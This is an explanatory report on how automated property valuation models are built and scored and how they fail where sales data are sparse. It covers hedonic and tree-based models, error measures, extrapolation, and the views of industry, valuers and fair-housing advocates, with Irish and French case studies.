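# How Predictive Models Fail Where Data Are Sparse: Evidence from Automated Property Valuation

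## How an automated valuation is made and scored

An automated valuation model (AVM) is a computer program that estimates a property's market value from data, without a new inspection. In an appraisal, the older method, a professional chooses a few comparable sales and adjusts for the differences. An AVM uses thousands or millions of recorded sales and produces an estimate in seconds. Market value is the price that a willing buyer and a willing seller, both well informed and neither under pressure, would agree on after proper marketing. Nobody can observe market value directly, but sale prices come close to it, so each new sale can be used to check an estimate. Few predictive systems can be checked so regularly, which makes AVMs a good place to study how prediction fails when data are sparse.

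Mortgage lenders use AVMs to judge whether a home is worth enough to secure a loan. In *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (Federal Register, 2024), six US agencies describe this use as increasingly frequent. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, run their own AVMs. Tax assessors use AVMs to value whole counties at once, investors use them to choose purchases and revalue portfolios, and listing sites show the estimates to buyers and sellers.

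The definition of an automated valuation model (AVM) varies with who uses the term. The US statute behind the 2024 rule covers only models that lenders and mortgage securitizers use to value a consumer's main home as collateral. The *Glossary of Terms & Definitions* from the European AVM Alliance, an industry body, excludes any human intervention once a valuation has begun. It therefore puts tax assessors' systems in a separate category, because staff often adjust the results, although the statistical problem is the same as for AVMs.

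### From sale records to an estimate

The tax assessor for Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, publishes its entire model. Staff start with nine years of sales, about 400,000 of them, and attach around 100 features to each, such as floor area, age, school district, flood risk and distance to public transport (Cook County Assessor's Office, *model-res-avm*, 2023). They remove outliers and sales that were not at arm's length, such as those between relatives. They then hold back the most recent 10 percent of sales, fit the model to the rest, and compare its predictions with the held-back prices. Once satisfied with the results, they refit the model on all the sales and estimate what each of the county's 1.1 million homes would have sold for on January 1 of the assessment year. They give near-identical townhouses in one complex the same value and round most figures to the nearest $1,000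 as a reminder that they are estimates. Analysts also review the results by hand.

The Welsh council tax revaluation planned for 2028 has a similar design. The Valuation Office Agency's *Automated Valuation Model*, a public record of the British government's system, lists about 200,000 sales for training and testing, and 1.5 million homes to value. So at least 1.3 million homes in Wales and at least 700,000 in Cook County have no sale in the data.

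The simplest way to get from features to a price is a hedonic model, which treats a home as a bundle of features and estimates what each contributes. In its usual form it is

ln(Pᵢ) = α + β₁xᵢ₁ + β₂xᵢ₂ + … + βₖxᵢₖ + εᵢ

Here Pᵢ is the sale price of home i, the x's are its features, each β is the effect of one feature, α is a constant and εᵢ is whatever the features leave unexplained. Least-squares regression picks the α and β's that minimize the sum of the squared εᵢ. Because the left side is a logarithm, adding an effect on the right multiplies the price. If a garage has an effect of 0.10 and a busy road has an effect of −0.05, a home with both has a net effect of 0.05, which multiplies its price by about 1.051. A home otherwise worth $250,000 would be valued at about $262,800.

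The equation is easy to read but rigid, because a garage adds the same percentage in every neighborhood unless the analyst writes in an exception. A regression tree can vary the effect of a garage by neighborhood without the analyst specifying it. The fitting program finds the yes-or-no question that best separates expensive sales from cheap ones, such as whether the living area exceeds 1,225 square feet. It splits the sales into two groups by the answer, then repeats the search within each group. A group that is not split further is called a leaf, and in the basic version every home that falls into a leaf is valued at the average price of that leaf's training sales.

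In an example from the Cook County Assessor's Office, which uses sales from Ames, Iowa, a single tree values a home built in 1997 at $184,306. It gives the same value to ten other sales in the same leaf, including a house from 1959 and one from 2008, with lots ranging from under 8,000 to almost 20,000 square feet. An appraiser shown these as comparable sales, the office writes, "would probably laugh at you." Because one small tree is too crude, practical models combine many. A random forest grows each tree on a different random sample of the sales, usually with a random choice of features at each split, and averages the results. A boosted model grows its trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors left by the earlier trees, and adds up the results. In the Ames example, the second tree adds $3,322 to the value of the 1997 home and $10,207 to that of the 2008 home, so the two no longer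 have the same value. After ten trees, none of the ten sales has been in the same leaf as the 1997 home in every tree, and the closest two have shared its leaf in six.

Whether the flexible methods predict better depends partly on how much data they have. Cook County tried linear models, random forests and neural networks before settling on boosted trees, which had the lowest error on its test sales. In *One size fits all*, Marc Francke, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, argues that machine learning does not really outperform a well-built statistical model of house prices, because flexible algorithms need many examples and property markets produce few. An equation with a fixed form can work with fewer. Cook County and Francke could easily both be right, since a county with 400,000 sales poses a different problem from a town with 2,500.

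### Three kinds of thin data

A shortage of data can mean few sales nearby, few sales of similar homes, or sales that do not represent the housing stock, and each problem needs a different remedy.

Where few homes nearby have sold, as in many rural areas, a model has little evidence of how location affects value, even if the house itself is ordinary. In its *Standard on Automated Valuation Models (AVMs)* (2018), the International Association of Assessing Officers (IAAO), the professional body for tax assessors, recommends including older sales, with prices adjusted to current levels, and also allows appraisals of unsold homes as extra data points. But older sales reflect older market conditions. Francke asks whether an owner would prefer an estimate accurate to within 10 percent today or one accurate to within 2 percent for the market of six months ago. The older, more precise estimate may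 be better for a single house, but it is worse for a large portfolio, because random errors cancel out across properties and the error from the time lag does not.

Analysts can also use sales from a wider area. Until 2020, Cook County fitted a separate model for each township. It then switched to a single model for the whole county and found it more accurate. Pooling works as long as property features have similar effects on value across the areas, or the model has enough data to learn the differences.

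Similar homes can be scarce even in a busy market. A mansion on a street of small apartments has hundreds of sales around it, but perhaps none of a similar home. The IAAO gives the example of an expensive development still under construction, when the model contains few sales at such prices, and advises giving no estimate where the data fall outside acceptable limits. It also suggests, as a rule of thumb, at least five sales, and preferably fifteen, for every variable in the model. This rule does little to guard against a shortage of similar homes. A model with 100 features would need 1,500 sales at the preferred ratio, and Cook County has more than 250 times that many, so it would meet the rule even if none of the homes sold were mansions.

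Even when sales are plentiful, the homes that sold may not represent those that did not. The Valuation Office Agency considers its Welsh sales representative overall but notes that new houses make up a larger share of sales than of the housing stock. Cook County checks for such differences with a regression that uses a home's recorded features and location to predict whether it sold in the previous two years. If a feature predicts selling, sold and unsold homes differ in that feature. The county admits that the check cannot detect differences in features it does not record. For example, sellers may have repainted or put in a new kitchen. More sales of the same kind do not fix this, because additional renovated homes only make the estimate of what renovated homes are worth more precise.

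### Price noise and model ignorance

An AVM would make errors even with ideal data. Two identical houses on the same street can sell for different amounts in the same week because one seller had to move or one buyer bargained badly. Francke treats the sale price as market value plus transaction noise, and puts the typical size of that noise (its standard deviation) at around 7 percent. This noise "cannot be modeled away", so no AVM can predict individual sale prices with a smaller typical error.

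Sale prices also vary because of features missing from the records. Cook County has a field for a home's condition, but over 98 percent of homes carry the same entry, and its staff cannot see interiors. A model without that information would value a house the same whether it was dilapidated or immaculate. In this report, "price noise" means all the variation in sale prices, from both sources, that would remain with unlimited data on the recorded features. "Model ignorance" means the error that arises because the model was trained on too few similar cases.

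The simplest possible AVM shows why only one of them shrinks. Suppose it values a home at the average price of n recent sales of homes with the same recorded features, and that prices of such homes scatter around their average with standard deviation s. The expected squared error of the estimate, measured against the home's own sale price, is

s² + s²/n

The first term is price noise, the scatter of the one price to be predicted. The second is model ignorance, the error in an average taken over only n sales. With s at 10 percent, the typical error is 14.1 percent with one comparable sale, 11.2 percent with four, 10.2 percent with twenty-five and 10.05 percent with a hundred, so most of the improvement comes from the first few sales. The formula holds only if the n sales represent the home in question. If they are all renovated and it is not, there is a third error that increasing n does not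 remove.

Francke studied roughly 2,500 sales of 2,000 homes between 2001 and 2017 in Heemstede, an expensive Dutch town with large and varied houses. A regression on an extensive set of features left errors with a standard deviation of 17.1 percent. Francke then allowed each house its own fixed premium or discount, which the model can estimate when a house has sold more than once. These house-specific differences had a standard deviation of 13.9 percent, about twice the transaction noise. Much of the apparent randomness in that market therefore comes from lasting differences between houses that the records miss. An earlier sale of the same house or data on another feature might reveal these differences, but more sales of other houses would not.

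### Measuring the errors

The basic measure, the signed error, is the estimate minus the sale price, divided by the sale price. A positive error means the model valued the home too high. The median absolute percentage error is the median of these errors with their signs dropped. PPE10 is the share of estimates within 10 percent of the sale price. Signed errors show bias, a tendency to value homes too high or too low overall, while the other two measures show how close estimates typically are to the sale price, regardless of direction.

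Here are five invented homes and two invented models.

| Home | Sale price | Model A estimate | Model A error | Model B estimate | Model B error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | $206,000 | +3% | $206,000 | +3% |
| 2 | $250,000 | $240,000 | −4% | $240,000 | −4% |
| 3 | $300,000 | $318,000 | +6% | $318,000 | +6% |
| 4 | $400,000 | $356,000 | −11% | $260,000 | −35% |
| 5 | $500,000 | $560,000 | +12% | $800,000 | +60% |

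Ignoring sign, Model A's errors are 3, 4, 6, 11 and 12 percent, and Model B's are 3, 4, 6, 35 and 60 percent. Both models have a median error of 6 percent, and both have a PPE10 of 60 percent because three of their five estimates fall within 10 percent. They score the same on these two measures even though Model B overvalues one home by $300,000. Their mean absolute errors do differ, at 7.2 percent for Model A and 21.6 percent for Model B. If homes 4 and 5 represent the thin market and the other three the ordinary one, the median does not reflect the size of the errors on the unusual homes, and PPE10 shows only that those errors exceed 10 percent.

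The choice of measure can also change which model looks best. Steurer, Hill and Pfeifer (2021), in *Metrics for evaluating the performance of machine learning based automated valuation models*, fitted five models to apartment sales in Graz, Austria, and scored them on 48 measures. A random forest ranked first on 30 of them, but each of the five models, including the plain hedonic regression, ranked first on at least one. They also object to measures that treat overvaluation and undervaluation unequally. Home 5, sold at $500,000 and valued by Model B at $800,000, counts as a 60 percent error. If it had sold at $800,000 and been valued at $500,000, the error would be 37.5 percent. Taking the logarithm of the ratio of estimate to price removes this imbalance.

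Price noise limits all these scores. If Francke's 7 percent is right and the noise follows a bell curve, a model that estimated the true market value of every home exactly would still have a median error of nearly 5 percent and a PPE10 of about 85 percent. A model that scores much better on individual sales has probably had access to the prices, so the European AVM Alliance insists on blind tests, in which the AVM cannot use the price it is predicting.

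Users also consider information that these measures leave out. Many AVMs attach a confidence score or a forecast standard deviation (the model's estimate of its typical percentage error) to each valuation, and tax offices check whether valuation errors run in opposite directions for cheap and expensive homes. Lenders look at the hit rate, the share of requested properties for which the AVM returns a value. Returning no value for homes with large errors lowers the hit rate but improves the accuracy measures. If Model B returned no value for homes 4 and 5, its hit rate would drop to 60 percent, its median error would fall from 6 percent to 4, and its PPE10 would rise to 100 percent, even though its estimates for the other three homes would be unchanged.

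## Three views on valuing homes where few have sold

AVM providers, and many of the lenders who buy from them, consider it a strength that a model can produce no estimate when a home is too hard to value. Valuers (the usual European word for appraisers) answer that an unusual home needs a qualified person whether or not the model produces an estimate. Fair-housing researchers and advocates ask who lives in the homes with the largest errors, and whether the prices used to measure those errors are fair. Much of the American side of this argument comes from letters to federal regulators between 2021 and 2023, so the writers were lobbying as well as explaining their views.

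### The providers' case: an error estimate for every home

An AVM can give the lender both a value and a measure of how far off it might be, whereas an appraisal usually gives only the value. Under the European AVM Alliance's *Key Requirements to be fulfilled for AVMs receiving the "EAA AVM Label"*, a member's model must attach to each valuation a confidence measure that converts directly into a forecast standard deviation (FSD). According to a 2025 brochure from ICE, an American provider, an FSD of 5 on a $100,000 home means a 68 percent chance that the actual value lies between $95,000 and $105,000. ICE's confidence score is 100 minus the FSD, so this home would score 95. In August 2025 MISMO (2025), the standards body of the US mortgage industry, released a common confidence score to help lenders judge AVM risk more consistently.

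Lenders can base loan limits on such a number. According to PwC's *AVM benchmarking survey 2026* (2026), some cap the loan, as a share of the home's value, according to the model's confidence and the probability that the home will be worth less than the debt. Suppose a lender accepts about a 2 percent chance that the home is already worth less than the loan. If errors follow a bell curve, the lender can lend at most the estimate minus two FSDs. That is 90 percent of the estimate when the FSD is 5 percent, but only 60 percent when it is 20 percent. The lender's risk is the same in both cases, provided the FSD is right.

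The lender can also decline to use the estimate. ICE sells models that balance coverage and accuracy differently. Its SafeValue model, meant for clients who want few large errors, covers 83 percent of US counties, values homes between $50,000 and $3 million, and has FSDs from 5 to 20. SiteX Value, meant for clients who need a figure for every property, covers 99 percent of counties, with FSDs as high as 96. On a $100,000 home, an FSD of 96 gives a range from $4,000 to $196,000. A range that wide gives the lender almost no information about the home, but it does show that the estimate is unreliable.

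Hungary bars banks from using statistical valuations where few homes have sold. The European Mortgage Federation and European AVM Alliance's *Joint Paper on the Use of Automated Valuation Models in Europe* (2025) lists the conditions for using one. The home must be a finished apartment of up to 150 square meters, in or around the capital or in a major city. At least ten properties must have sold in the same settlement in the past year, at recorded prices no more than 30 percent apart, and the total debt on the home may not exceed 60 percent of its value. Ten sales would be plenty if they all resembled the apartment, because by the formula for averaging comparable sales, the typical error would be only about 5 percent larger than with unlimited data. The limit on the spread of prices is a rough check that they do.

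Providers also present the absence of human judgment as a safeguard against bias. The European AVM Alliance's *European Standards for Statistical Valuation Methods for Residential Properties* (2022) call these methods "entirely objective" because they calculate values from measurable characteristics of the property and its location. Those characteristics do not include the owner's race, and nobody meets the owner. The Alliance warns in its glossary that even an analyst who adjusts a model's output may introduce bias. Italian banks use AVMs to assess the performance of human valuers, according to the joint paper.

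Appraisers may also be in short supply. In *Waivers, AUS are lenders' hedge against any UAD 3.6 crunch*, McNamara (2026) described American lenders preparing for a shortage as an aging profession faced a new reporting format. Two of them, AnnieMac and Lower, were relying on in-house teams and on waivers, under which an automated underwriting system lets a loan proceed without an appraisal. In a shortage, the alternative to a model's estimate may be waiting weeks for an appraiser.

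Lenders' groups used these arguments against the stricter parts of the US rule on AVM quality. The American Bankers Association said the 2023 proposal would probably discourage AVM technology, the ABA Banking Journal reported. NAFCU, a credit union association, called a separate nondiscrimination requirement duplicative and burdensome, and wanted AVM providers to be responsible for complying with discrimination law. The Mortgage Bankers Association and the Consumer Bankers Association warned against expecting lenders to correct systemic bias, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Industry Bodies Raise Concerns Over Proposed AVM Regulations* (2023).

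### The valuers' case: someone must answer for the value

The professional bodies hold that a valuer must take responsibility for a valuation. Under the 2025 rulebook of the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), quoted in RICS's *AI or Automated Valuation Model* (2025), an AVM output does not comply with the standards until a valuer has applied professional judgment to it. The International Valuation Standards Council takes the same position, according to the Cypriot valuers' association in Politis' *Online Property Valuations Are No Substitute for Professional Assessment*.

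The European Group of Valuers' Associations (TEGOVA) represents 70,000 valuers in 38 countries, according to the editorial *In European valuation standards, the operative word is "European"*. Its standards treat an automated valuation model (AVM) as one tool among several. To use one, valuers must be able to satisfy themselves and their clients that the AVM report, its inputs and its outputs are relevant, according to *Assessing the accuracy of individual property values estimated by automated valuation models* (Matysiak, 2023). Matysiak argues that most AVM reports would need to become more transparent for a valuer to do this, and proposes minimum contents for each report.

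A signature does not make an estimate more accurate, so the case for having a person sign rests on what that person can do, such as inspect the home. The Appraisal Institute (2021), the largest American association of appraisers, pointed out to the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac that a sound exterior can hide a ruined interior. The European AVM Alliance's standards assume that the characteristics a user submits reflect the home's condition. The institute objects just as strongly to "hybrid" appraisals, in which a third party inspects the home and an appraiser who never saw it must answer for its condition. It called this arrangement the worst situation for its members.

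An appraiser can also change method where comparable sales are lacking. On tribal lands in the United States, there may be no completed sales to compare and no market rents. The institute cites Fannie Mae guidance that calls for the cost approach there, which values a home from its land, labor and materials, less depreciation. The alliance's standards exclude this approach because they cover only methods that infer a home's value from the known values of others. The option to change method is probably the valuers' best argument about thin markets in particular, since it does not depend on appraisers being better at interpreting the same few sales. But the cost approach also relies on market information, as the institute says, so it too should suffer when there is little.

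Valuers doubt that models will remove bias. Craig Steinley, then the institute's president, told a federal hearing that the idea that policy could easily remove biases, some of them systemic, was "potentially short-sighted and dangerous." He added in *Written Testimony of Craig Steinley* (2023) that much of the research on valuation bias had examined AVM data instead of appraisals. He also recalled that in late 2021 the chief executive of the listing site Zillow had said market value was difficult to estimate accurately. That remark shows that one large user of models ran into trouble, but not whether appraisers would have done better.

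### The advocates' case: averages hide who bears the errors

The National Fair Housing Alliance and National Consumer Law Center (2023) argued that testing an AVM only on all homes together can hide poor performance in minority communities, because the rest of the data outweighs it. In a hypothetical test of 10,000 sales, 500 are in Black neighborhoods. If 60 percent of estimates in those neighborhoods and 90 percent elsewhere fall within 10 percent of the sale price, the overall share, known as PPE10, is 88.5 percent. Closing the gap completely would raise it by only 1.5 points. A lender comparing two models on overall PPE10 could easily prefer the one with the gap if it were slightly more accurate elsewhere.

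Their second complaint applies even to a model that predicts every sale price exactly, because the prices themselves may be too low. Past discrimination lowered prices in redlined areas, where lenders refused mortgages because of the residents' race, and the National Fair Housing Alliance (2022) says that nobody ever corrected those undervaluations. If a house would fetch $200,000 without that history but sells for $160,000, a model that predicts $160,000 has an error of zero. Comparing estimates with sale prices can show that a model is less accurate in one neighborhood than in another, but not that the prices are too low. The two organizations make the same objection when testers use appraisals as the benchmark, since an appraisal may be biased too. The Center for Responsible Lending and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund warned that AVMs could copy appraisal bias "on a mass scale."

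Withholding race from the model does not answer either complaint, because other inputs can stand in for it. The National Community Reinvestment Coalition (2023), a group that campaigns for fair lending, gives the example of a model trained on photographs from property listings. Even with family pictures removed, the model could detect African wall hangings or a wheelchair ramp, and so learn to price homes partly by the race or disability of the people in them. The coalition therefore wants testers to compare a model's values for similar homes in different neighborhoods, as well as checking its inputs. This fits the legal theory of disparate impact, under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even without proof of intent. The US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, took a similar view when it proposed the AVM rule. Its *Algorithms, artificial intelligence,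 and fairness in home appraisals* says that algorithms can cloak biased inputs in "a false mantle of objectivity."

The National Fair Housing Alliance and National Consumer Law Center argue that sparse data make matters worse. They say that if the training sales or the test sample contain too few homes from minority neighborhoods, the model can amplify errors there and random testing can miss them. They add that AVMs are more likely to be used to value cheap homes bought on installment contracts from the seller, and Black buyers use these contracts disproportionately.

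This is not an argument for returning to appraisers. The National Fair Housing Alliance criticized their training and licensing, and pointed to thousands of appraisal reports containing race-related language. It also opposed exempting the AVMs that appraisers use, because a lender may rely on the same model elsewhere.

### What they concede to one another

The providers concede several points to the valuers. The alliance's standards acknowledge that the amount and detail of available data limit how accurate a method can be. When important data are missing or unreliable, they advise that the user not use the method for that valuation or that the provider report lower expected accuracy. Dutch banks may lend on an AVM's figure only after a valuer has approved it, and the industry's joint paper does not object to this arrangement. The same paper reports that in some countries AVMs are tested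 against surveyors' valuations because buyers and sellers misstate sale prices for tax reasons. In those countries, the industry accepts surveyors' estimates as a better benchmark than reported prices.

The Appraisal Institute accepts that not every case needs a full inspection. It also says value is best expressed as a range, which is close to what an AVM with an FSD provides. Steinley supported including bias in the quality standards for AVMs. In 2022, TEGOVA's *European Valuer* published an article titled "Valuers and AVMs – from adversaries to Dream Team."

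The advocates' concessions are the most surprising, because some concern the buyers they most want to protect. The National Community Reinvestment Coalition notes that an appraisal can take one or two weeks, during which a household that needs a mortgage may lose the home to a cash buyer. A fast AVM would reduce that disadvantage. The coalition even suggests AVMs for manufactured homes that park owners sell on credit to people with few other options, since those buyers are unlikely to get an appraisal. However, a model may not have enough recorded prices to value such homes well. The coalition also accepts the valuers' objection that nobody visits the home, though it expects the resulting errors to matter less across a whole portfolio.

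The National Consumer Law Center (2022) called for public accuracy standards but also named areas where appraisal waivers may be appropriate. In their joint letter, the Center and the National Fair Housing Alliance agreed with the industry that the rule should stay flexible and not prescribe particular tests, because the methods keep changing.

### The facts in dispute

Few of these organizations would have a model value every home, or a person inspect every home. Where to draw the line depends largely on five questions that evidence can help to answer:

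1. How much accuracy do models lose in thin markets, and do appraisers lose less?
2. Does a model's stated confidence hold within each area and type of home, or only on average?
3. Do errors measured on homes that sold also describe the homes that did not?
4. Why do errors differ between neighborhoods, a question that both the Urban Institute, a research organization, and Veros, an AVM provider, have studied?
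5. Would the tests that regulators require find these failures?

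## What different models predict where they have no nearby sales

How much accuracy a model loses in a thin market depends partly on how it values homes that have no comparable sales. Given a home's features, a fitted model returns a value even if nothing similar has sold. Statisticians call this extrapolation when the home lies outside the range of the training data or combines features in a way that no training sale did. Where sales are plentiful, different models tend to give similar estimates because they are fitted to the same sales. Outside the data, no sales constrain the estimates, so they depend mostly on each model's mathematical form.

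### One large house and four models

Suppose floor area is the only recorded feature, and every home in the training data has between 80 and 200 square meters. Prices follow a straight line closely:

price in euros = 50,000 + 2,000 × area in square meters

Four models fitted to such sales give similar values inside the range and very different ones for a house of 400 square meters.

| Model | 150 m² | 200 m² | 400 m² |
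|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | €350,000 | €450,000 | €850,000 |
| Straight line for the logarithm of price | €328,000 | €450,000 | €1,603,000 |
| Tree with leaves 20 m² wide | €350,000 | €430,000 | €430,000 |
| Gaussian process around a constant average | about €350,000 | about €450,000 | about €340,000 |

The straight line adds €2,000 for every extra square meter and reaches €850,000 at 400 square meters. Hedonic models usually predict the logarithm of the price, which makes each extra square meter add a constant percentage. The version in the table agrees with the straight line at 80 and 200 square meters and differs from it by at most about 7 percent in between. Francke's regression errors in Heemstede had a standard deviation of 17.1 percent. With that much scatter, a hundred sales could easily be too few to show which model fits better, yet at 400 square meters the logarithmic model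 predicts almost twice the price that the straight line does.

The tree's top leaf covers homes of 180 to 200 square meters, which sold for about €430,000 on average. Every larger home falls into the same leaf and gets the same value. A random forest averages many trees, so it can never predict a price above the highest in its training sales. *ForeCal* (2024), which presents a method for correcting neural networks' probabilities, uses this property to keep its outputs between 0 and 1. Boosted trees add up their outputs, so they can exceed the highest price. But no tree can separate homes by size above the largest in the data, so even boosted trees give a house of 400 square meters the same value as an otherwise identical one of 201.

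*Progression* (2024) used simulations to test how much this reduces accuracy. It trained an ordinary random forest and three methods designed to follow trends more closely on 1,000 simulated examples each, then tested them on inputs well beyond the training range. The ordinary forest did worst in every scenario. However, that result depends on the true relationship beyond the data. If prices really did level off at 200 square meters, the tree's predictions would be nearly right, and much better than the line's.

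Flat extrapolation also limits the error caused by bad records. If a clerk enters 2,000 square meters for a 200-square-meter home, the straight line predicts €4,050,000, while the tree predicts €430,000, which is close to the correct value.

### Why the line's interval hardly widens

Linear regression comes with a formula for its own uncertainty. With one feature, the variance of the error in predicting a new sale price at floor area x is

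σ²(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx)

Here σ² is the variance of prices around the line, n is the number of sales and x̄ is the average floor area. Sxx is the sum of the squared differences between each home's area and that average. The first two terms, σ² for price noise and σ²/n for error in the overall level, match the earlier formula for an average of n comparable sales. The last term comes from error in the slope and grows as a home's floor area gets further from the average.

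For example, in a sample of 100 sales with an average area of 140 square meters and a standard deviation of 30, Sxx is about 100 × 30², or 90,000. The large house is 260 square meters above the average, so the last term is 67,600/90,000, or about 0.75. The variance is 1.76σ² at 400 square meters and 1.01σ² at the center. The interval's width is proportional to the square root of the variance, so it is only about a third wider at 400 square meters than at the center. If σ is €30,000, the 95 percent prediction interval extends about €60,000 either side of the estimate for an average home and about €79,000 for the large one. The large house's interval therefore runs from €771,000 to €929,000, which excludes the other three models' estimates by hundreds of thousands of euros.

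More sales of ordinary homes make the interval more misleading. With 10,000 sales spread over the same sizes, the interval at 400 square meters would be only 0.4 percent wider than at the center, even though no home above 200 square meters had sold. The formula covers uncertainty about the line's height and slope, but it assumes that the same line applies above 200 square meters, which extra sales of smaller homes cannot test. Conformal prediction, which sets the width of intervals from errors on held-out sales, has the same problem when those sales include no large homes. The interval alone would not flag the house, but a separate warning based on distance from the training data could.

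### Back to the average

A Gaussian process, the method behind what geographers and mining engineers call kriging, starts from an average and adjusts it toward the prices of nearby sales. "Nearby" can mean close on the map or close in floor area. The model includes a rule for how quickly the correlation between two homes' values falls as the distance between them grows. With a single known price y, an overall average m and a correlation c between the two homes, and leaving price noise aside,

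estimate = m + c(y − m)

variance = τ²(1 − c²)

where τ is the standard deviation of home values around the average.

In the floor-area example the average is €330,000, and a home of 200 square meters has sold for €450,000. For a home of nearly the same size, with a correlation of 0.9, the estimate is €438,000 and the variance is 19 percent of its maximum. For the house of 400 square meters, with a correlation of 0.1, the estimate falls to €342,000 and the variance rises to 99 percent of its maximum. So the model values the large house below one half its size, while reporting that it is very uncertain. (A weaker pull toward the average also operates inside the data, where it tends to raise the estimates for cheap homes and lower those for expensive ones.)

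*Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) treats this growing uncertainty as an improvement on both trees, whose predictions stay flat, and linear models, which are overconfident. It proposes a tree that uses its leaf averages for cases close to the training examples and shifts gradually to a Gaussian process for cases further away.

But the variance cannot exceed τ², and τ is usually estimated from the spread of prices in the data. If τ is €60,000, which is how much the line's values vary across the training homes, then two standard deviations either side of €342,000 gives a range of about €223,000 to €461,000. If the straight line were true, the house would be worth almost twice the top of that range. A model that estimated τ and the correlation rule from the sales might give a wider range, but that range would still be based on homes of 80 to 200 square meters,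 not on any near 400.

The average need not be constant. *Modern approaches to building interpretable models of the property market* (2025) values land with a linear regression and adds kriging to capture local characteristics that the regression misses. With this method, estimates far from any sale return to the regression's value, which for the large house would again be €850,000. The choice of average therefore matters most where there are the fewest sales.

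In the Irish data described below, the average home cost €269,100 in rural areas and €542,400 in Dublin. A model that returns to a single national average where it has no nearby sales would probably overvalue a remote farmhouse, so rural areas may need their own average.

### Borrowing from neighboring areas in Ireland

A smooth additive model, also known as a generalized additive model, replaces the straight-line effects in a hedonic equation with curves and can add a surface for location:

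ln(price) = constant + f₁(floor area) + f₂(bedrooms) + … + g(location) + error

The fitting program penalizes bends in the curves and the surface, so they bend only where the sales give good evidence for it. Because the model adds the effects together, sales anywhere in the data help estimate what a larger floor area or a garage is worth. Only the location surface g relies on local sales, and because it is smooth, it also uses sales from neighboring areas. Analysts call this form of pooling "borrowing strength."

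*Irish Property Price Estimation Using A Flexible Geo-spatial Smoothing Approach* (Hurley and Sweeney, 2024) describes such a model for Dublin, built from 5,208 sales in 2018 with a Gaussian process as the location surface. In the postcode Dublin 20, which had only 24 sales, an agent looking for detached comparables would have found one. The additive model could use 567 detached houses from across the county, and it estimated that being detached raises the price per square meter about 16 percent above the average for all property types.

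Hurley and Sweeney tested the models by five-fold cross-validation, which divides the sales into five parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the other four. The additive model had a median absolute percentage error of 8.6 percent, compared with 12.1 percent for a linear model with postcodes and distances to transport and parks, and 10.9 percent for an estimate based on the median price per square meter of the nine nearest homes of the same type, adjusted for size. A random forest that included coordinates had an error of 8.8 percent and a slightly lower root mean squared error than the additive model. In a city with thousands of sales, the choice between these two models made little difference to accuracy. Hurley and Sweeney warned that forests might not extrapolate well outside the city, where few homes sell, but they had no rural sales to test this.

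Pooling across locations helped much less with rare types of home. For the six properties that sold for more than €3.5 million, the additive model's median error was 45 percent.

O'Donovan, Finley and Sweeney (2025) later extended the work to the whole of Ireland in *A spatio-temporal statistical model for property valuation at country-scale*. They used 29,458 properties and divided the country into six submarkets: Dublin, Cork, Limerick, Galway, other towns and rural areas. Their additive model lets the effects of features differ between submarkets. To account for location, it combines a Gaussian process surface with an adjustment for each postal region, and it pulls each adjustment toward those of adjoining regions. The table compares the model with a random forest. R² is the share of the variation in prices that the predictions account for.

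| Area | R², additive | R², forest | Median error, additive | Median error, forest | PPE10, additive | PPE10, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural | 0.70 | 0.52 | 16% | 56% | 48.6% | 13.1% |
| Towns | 0.83 | 0.71 | 13% | 33% | 57.0% | 23.5% |
| Dublin | 0.84 | 0.82 | 13% | 14% | 55.0% | 50.7% |
| Whole country | 0.85 | 0.87 | 14% | 14% | 55.5% | 55.5% |

The forest has a slightly higher R² nationally but performs much worse in rural areas. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that national scores hide how a model really performs. Fair-housing advocates make the same point about overall accuracy.

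However, the forest's figures are inconsistent. Its national PPE10 must lie between its lowest and highest scores in the six submarkets. The highest is Dublin's 50.7 percent, so a national figure of 55.5 percent is impossible if both describe the same predictions. The additive model's national figure does lie within its submarket range. Either some of the forest's results are wrong or they come from different fits, and the true rural gap could be much smaller than the reported 0.70 against 0.52.

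The comparison also favors the additive model because O'Donovan and colleagues designed it for Irish conditions but ran the forest with its software's default settings. Tuning might have helped the forest in rural areas, but probably not enough to close the large gap in the table.

A simpler version of the additive model, with the same feature effects everywhere, reached an R² of 0.78 in rural areas, higher than the version with separate effects for each submarket. Pooling might help there because separate rural effects have to rely on rural sales, but the higher R² may be weak evidence that it does. The two versions had nearly the same median error and PPE10, and O'Donovan and colleagues think the difference in R² is probably an artifact of the cross-validation. R² is sensitive to a few very large errors, and the submarket version greatly undervalued one rural property that sold for €3 million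 and had no text description from which to extract its features.

Even without these problems, the Irish tests would measure accuracy in places with few sales rather than places with none, because random cross-validation leaves other rural homes in the training data when it removes one. It also does not test predictions for homes larger than any in the data. Analysts often fit the curves in an additive model with natural cubic splines, which continue as straight lines past the last data point. Such a model therefore has much the same weakness as a linear one for the 400-square-meter house.

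### Three French departments with no sales

France's public database of property sales has no records for Bas-Rhin, Haut-Rhin and Moselle, three departments near the German border, because sales there are not part of its reporting system. Holvoet, Blier-Wong and Antonio (2026), in *A multi-view contrastive learning framework for spatial embeddings in risk modelling*, trained models on 200,000 sales from the rest of the country and mapped the models' predictions for these three departments. To isolate the effect of location, they had the model value each home in the dataset as if it stood at a given place, then averaged the results.

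Boosted trees that used latitude and longitude had no sales in the missing departments from which to learn a split, so they gave those departments the values of the nearest regions with sales. The map shows a few large blocks, each with a single value, and does not distinguish the city of Strasbourg from the countryside around it. The tree that gives every large house €430,000 does the same thing with size instead of location.

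Holvoet and colleagues then replaced the coordinates with spatial embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarize what a place is like. They collected a satellite image and counts of nearby shops, schools, health services and other amenities for each of 95,857 locations across Europe. They trained one neural network to turn a location's coordinates into a list of numbers, and other networks to turn its image and amenity counts into a list of the same length. The training made the two lists similar when they belonged to the same place and different when they did not. The first network could then produce an embedding for any place in Europe from its coordinates alone, and it had been trained without any prices.

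With embeddings as inputs, the boosted trees predicted lower values in the rural middle of the region and higher ones along the German border, where Strasbourg and other large cities lie. Holvoet and colleagues find this pattern intuitive, and it is more plausible than the blocks. The trees could now base their predictions for Strasbourg on cities elsewhere in France that look similar and have similar amenities, because a place outside the range of the training coordinates may still be well inside the range of the training embeddings.

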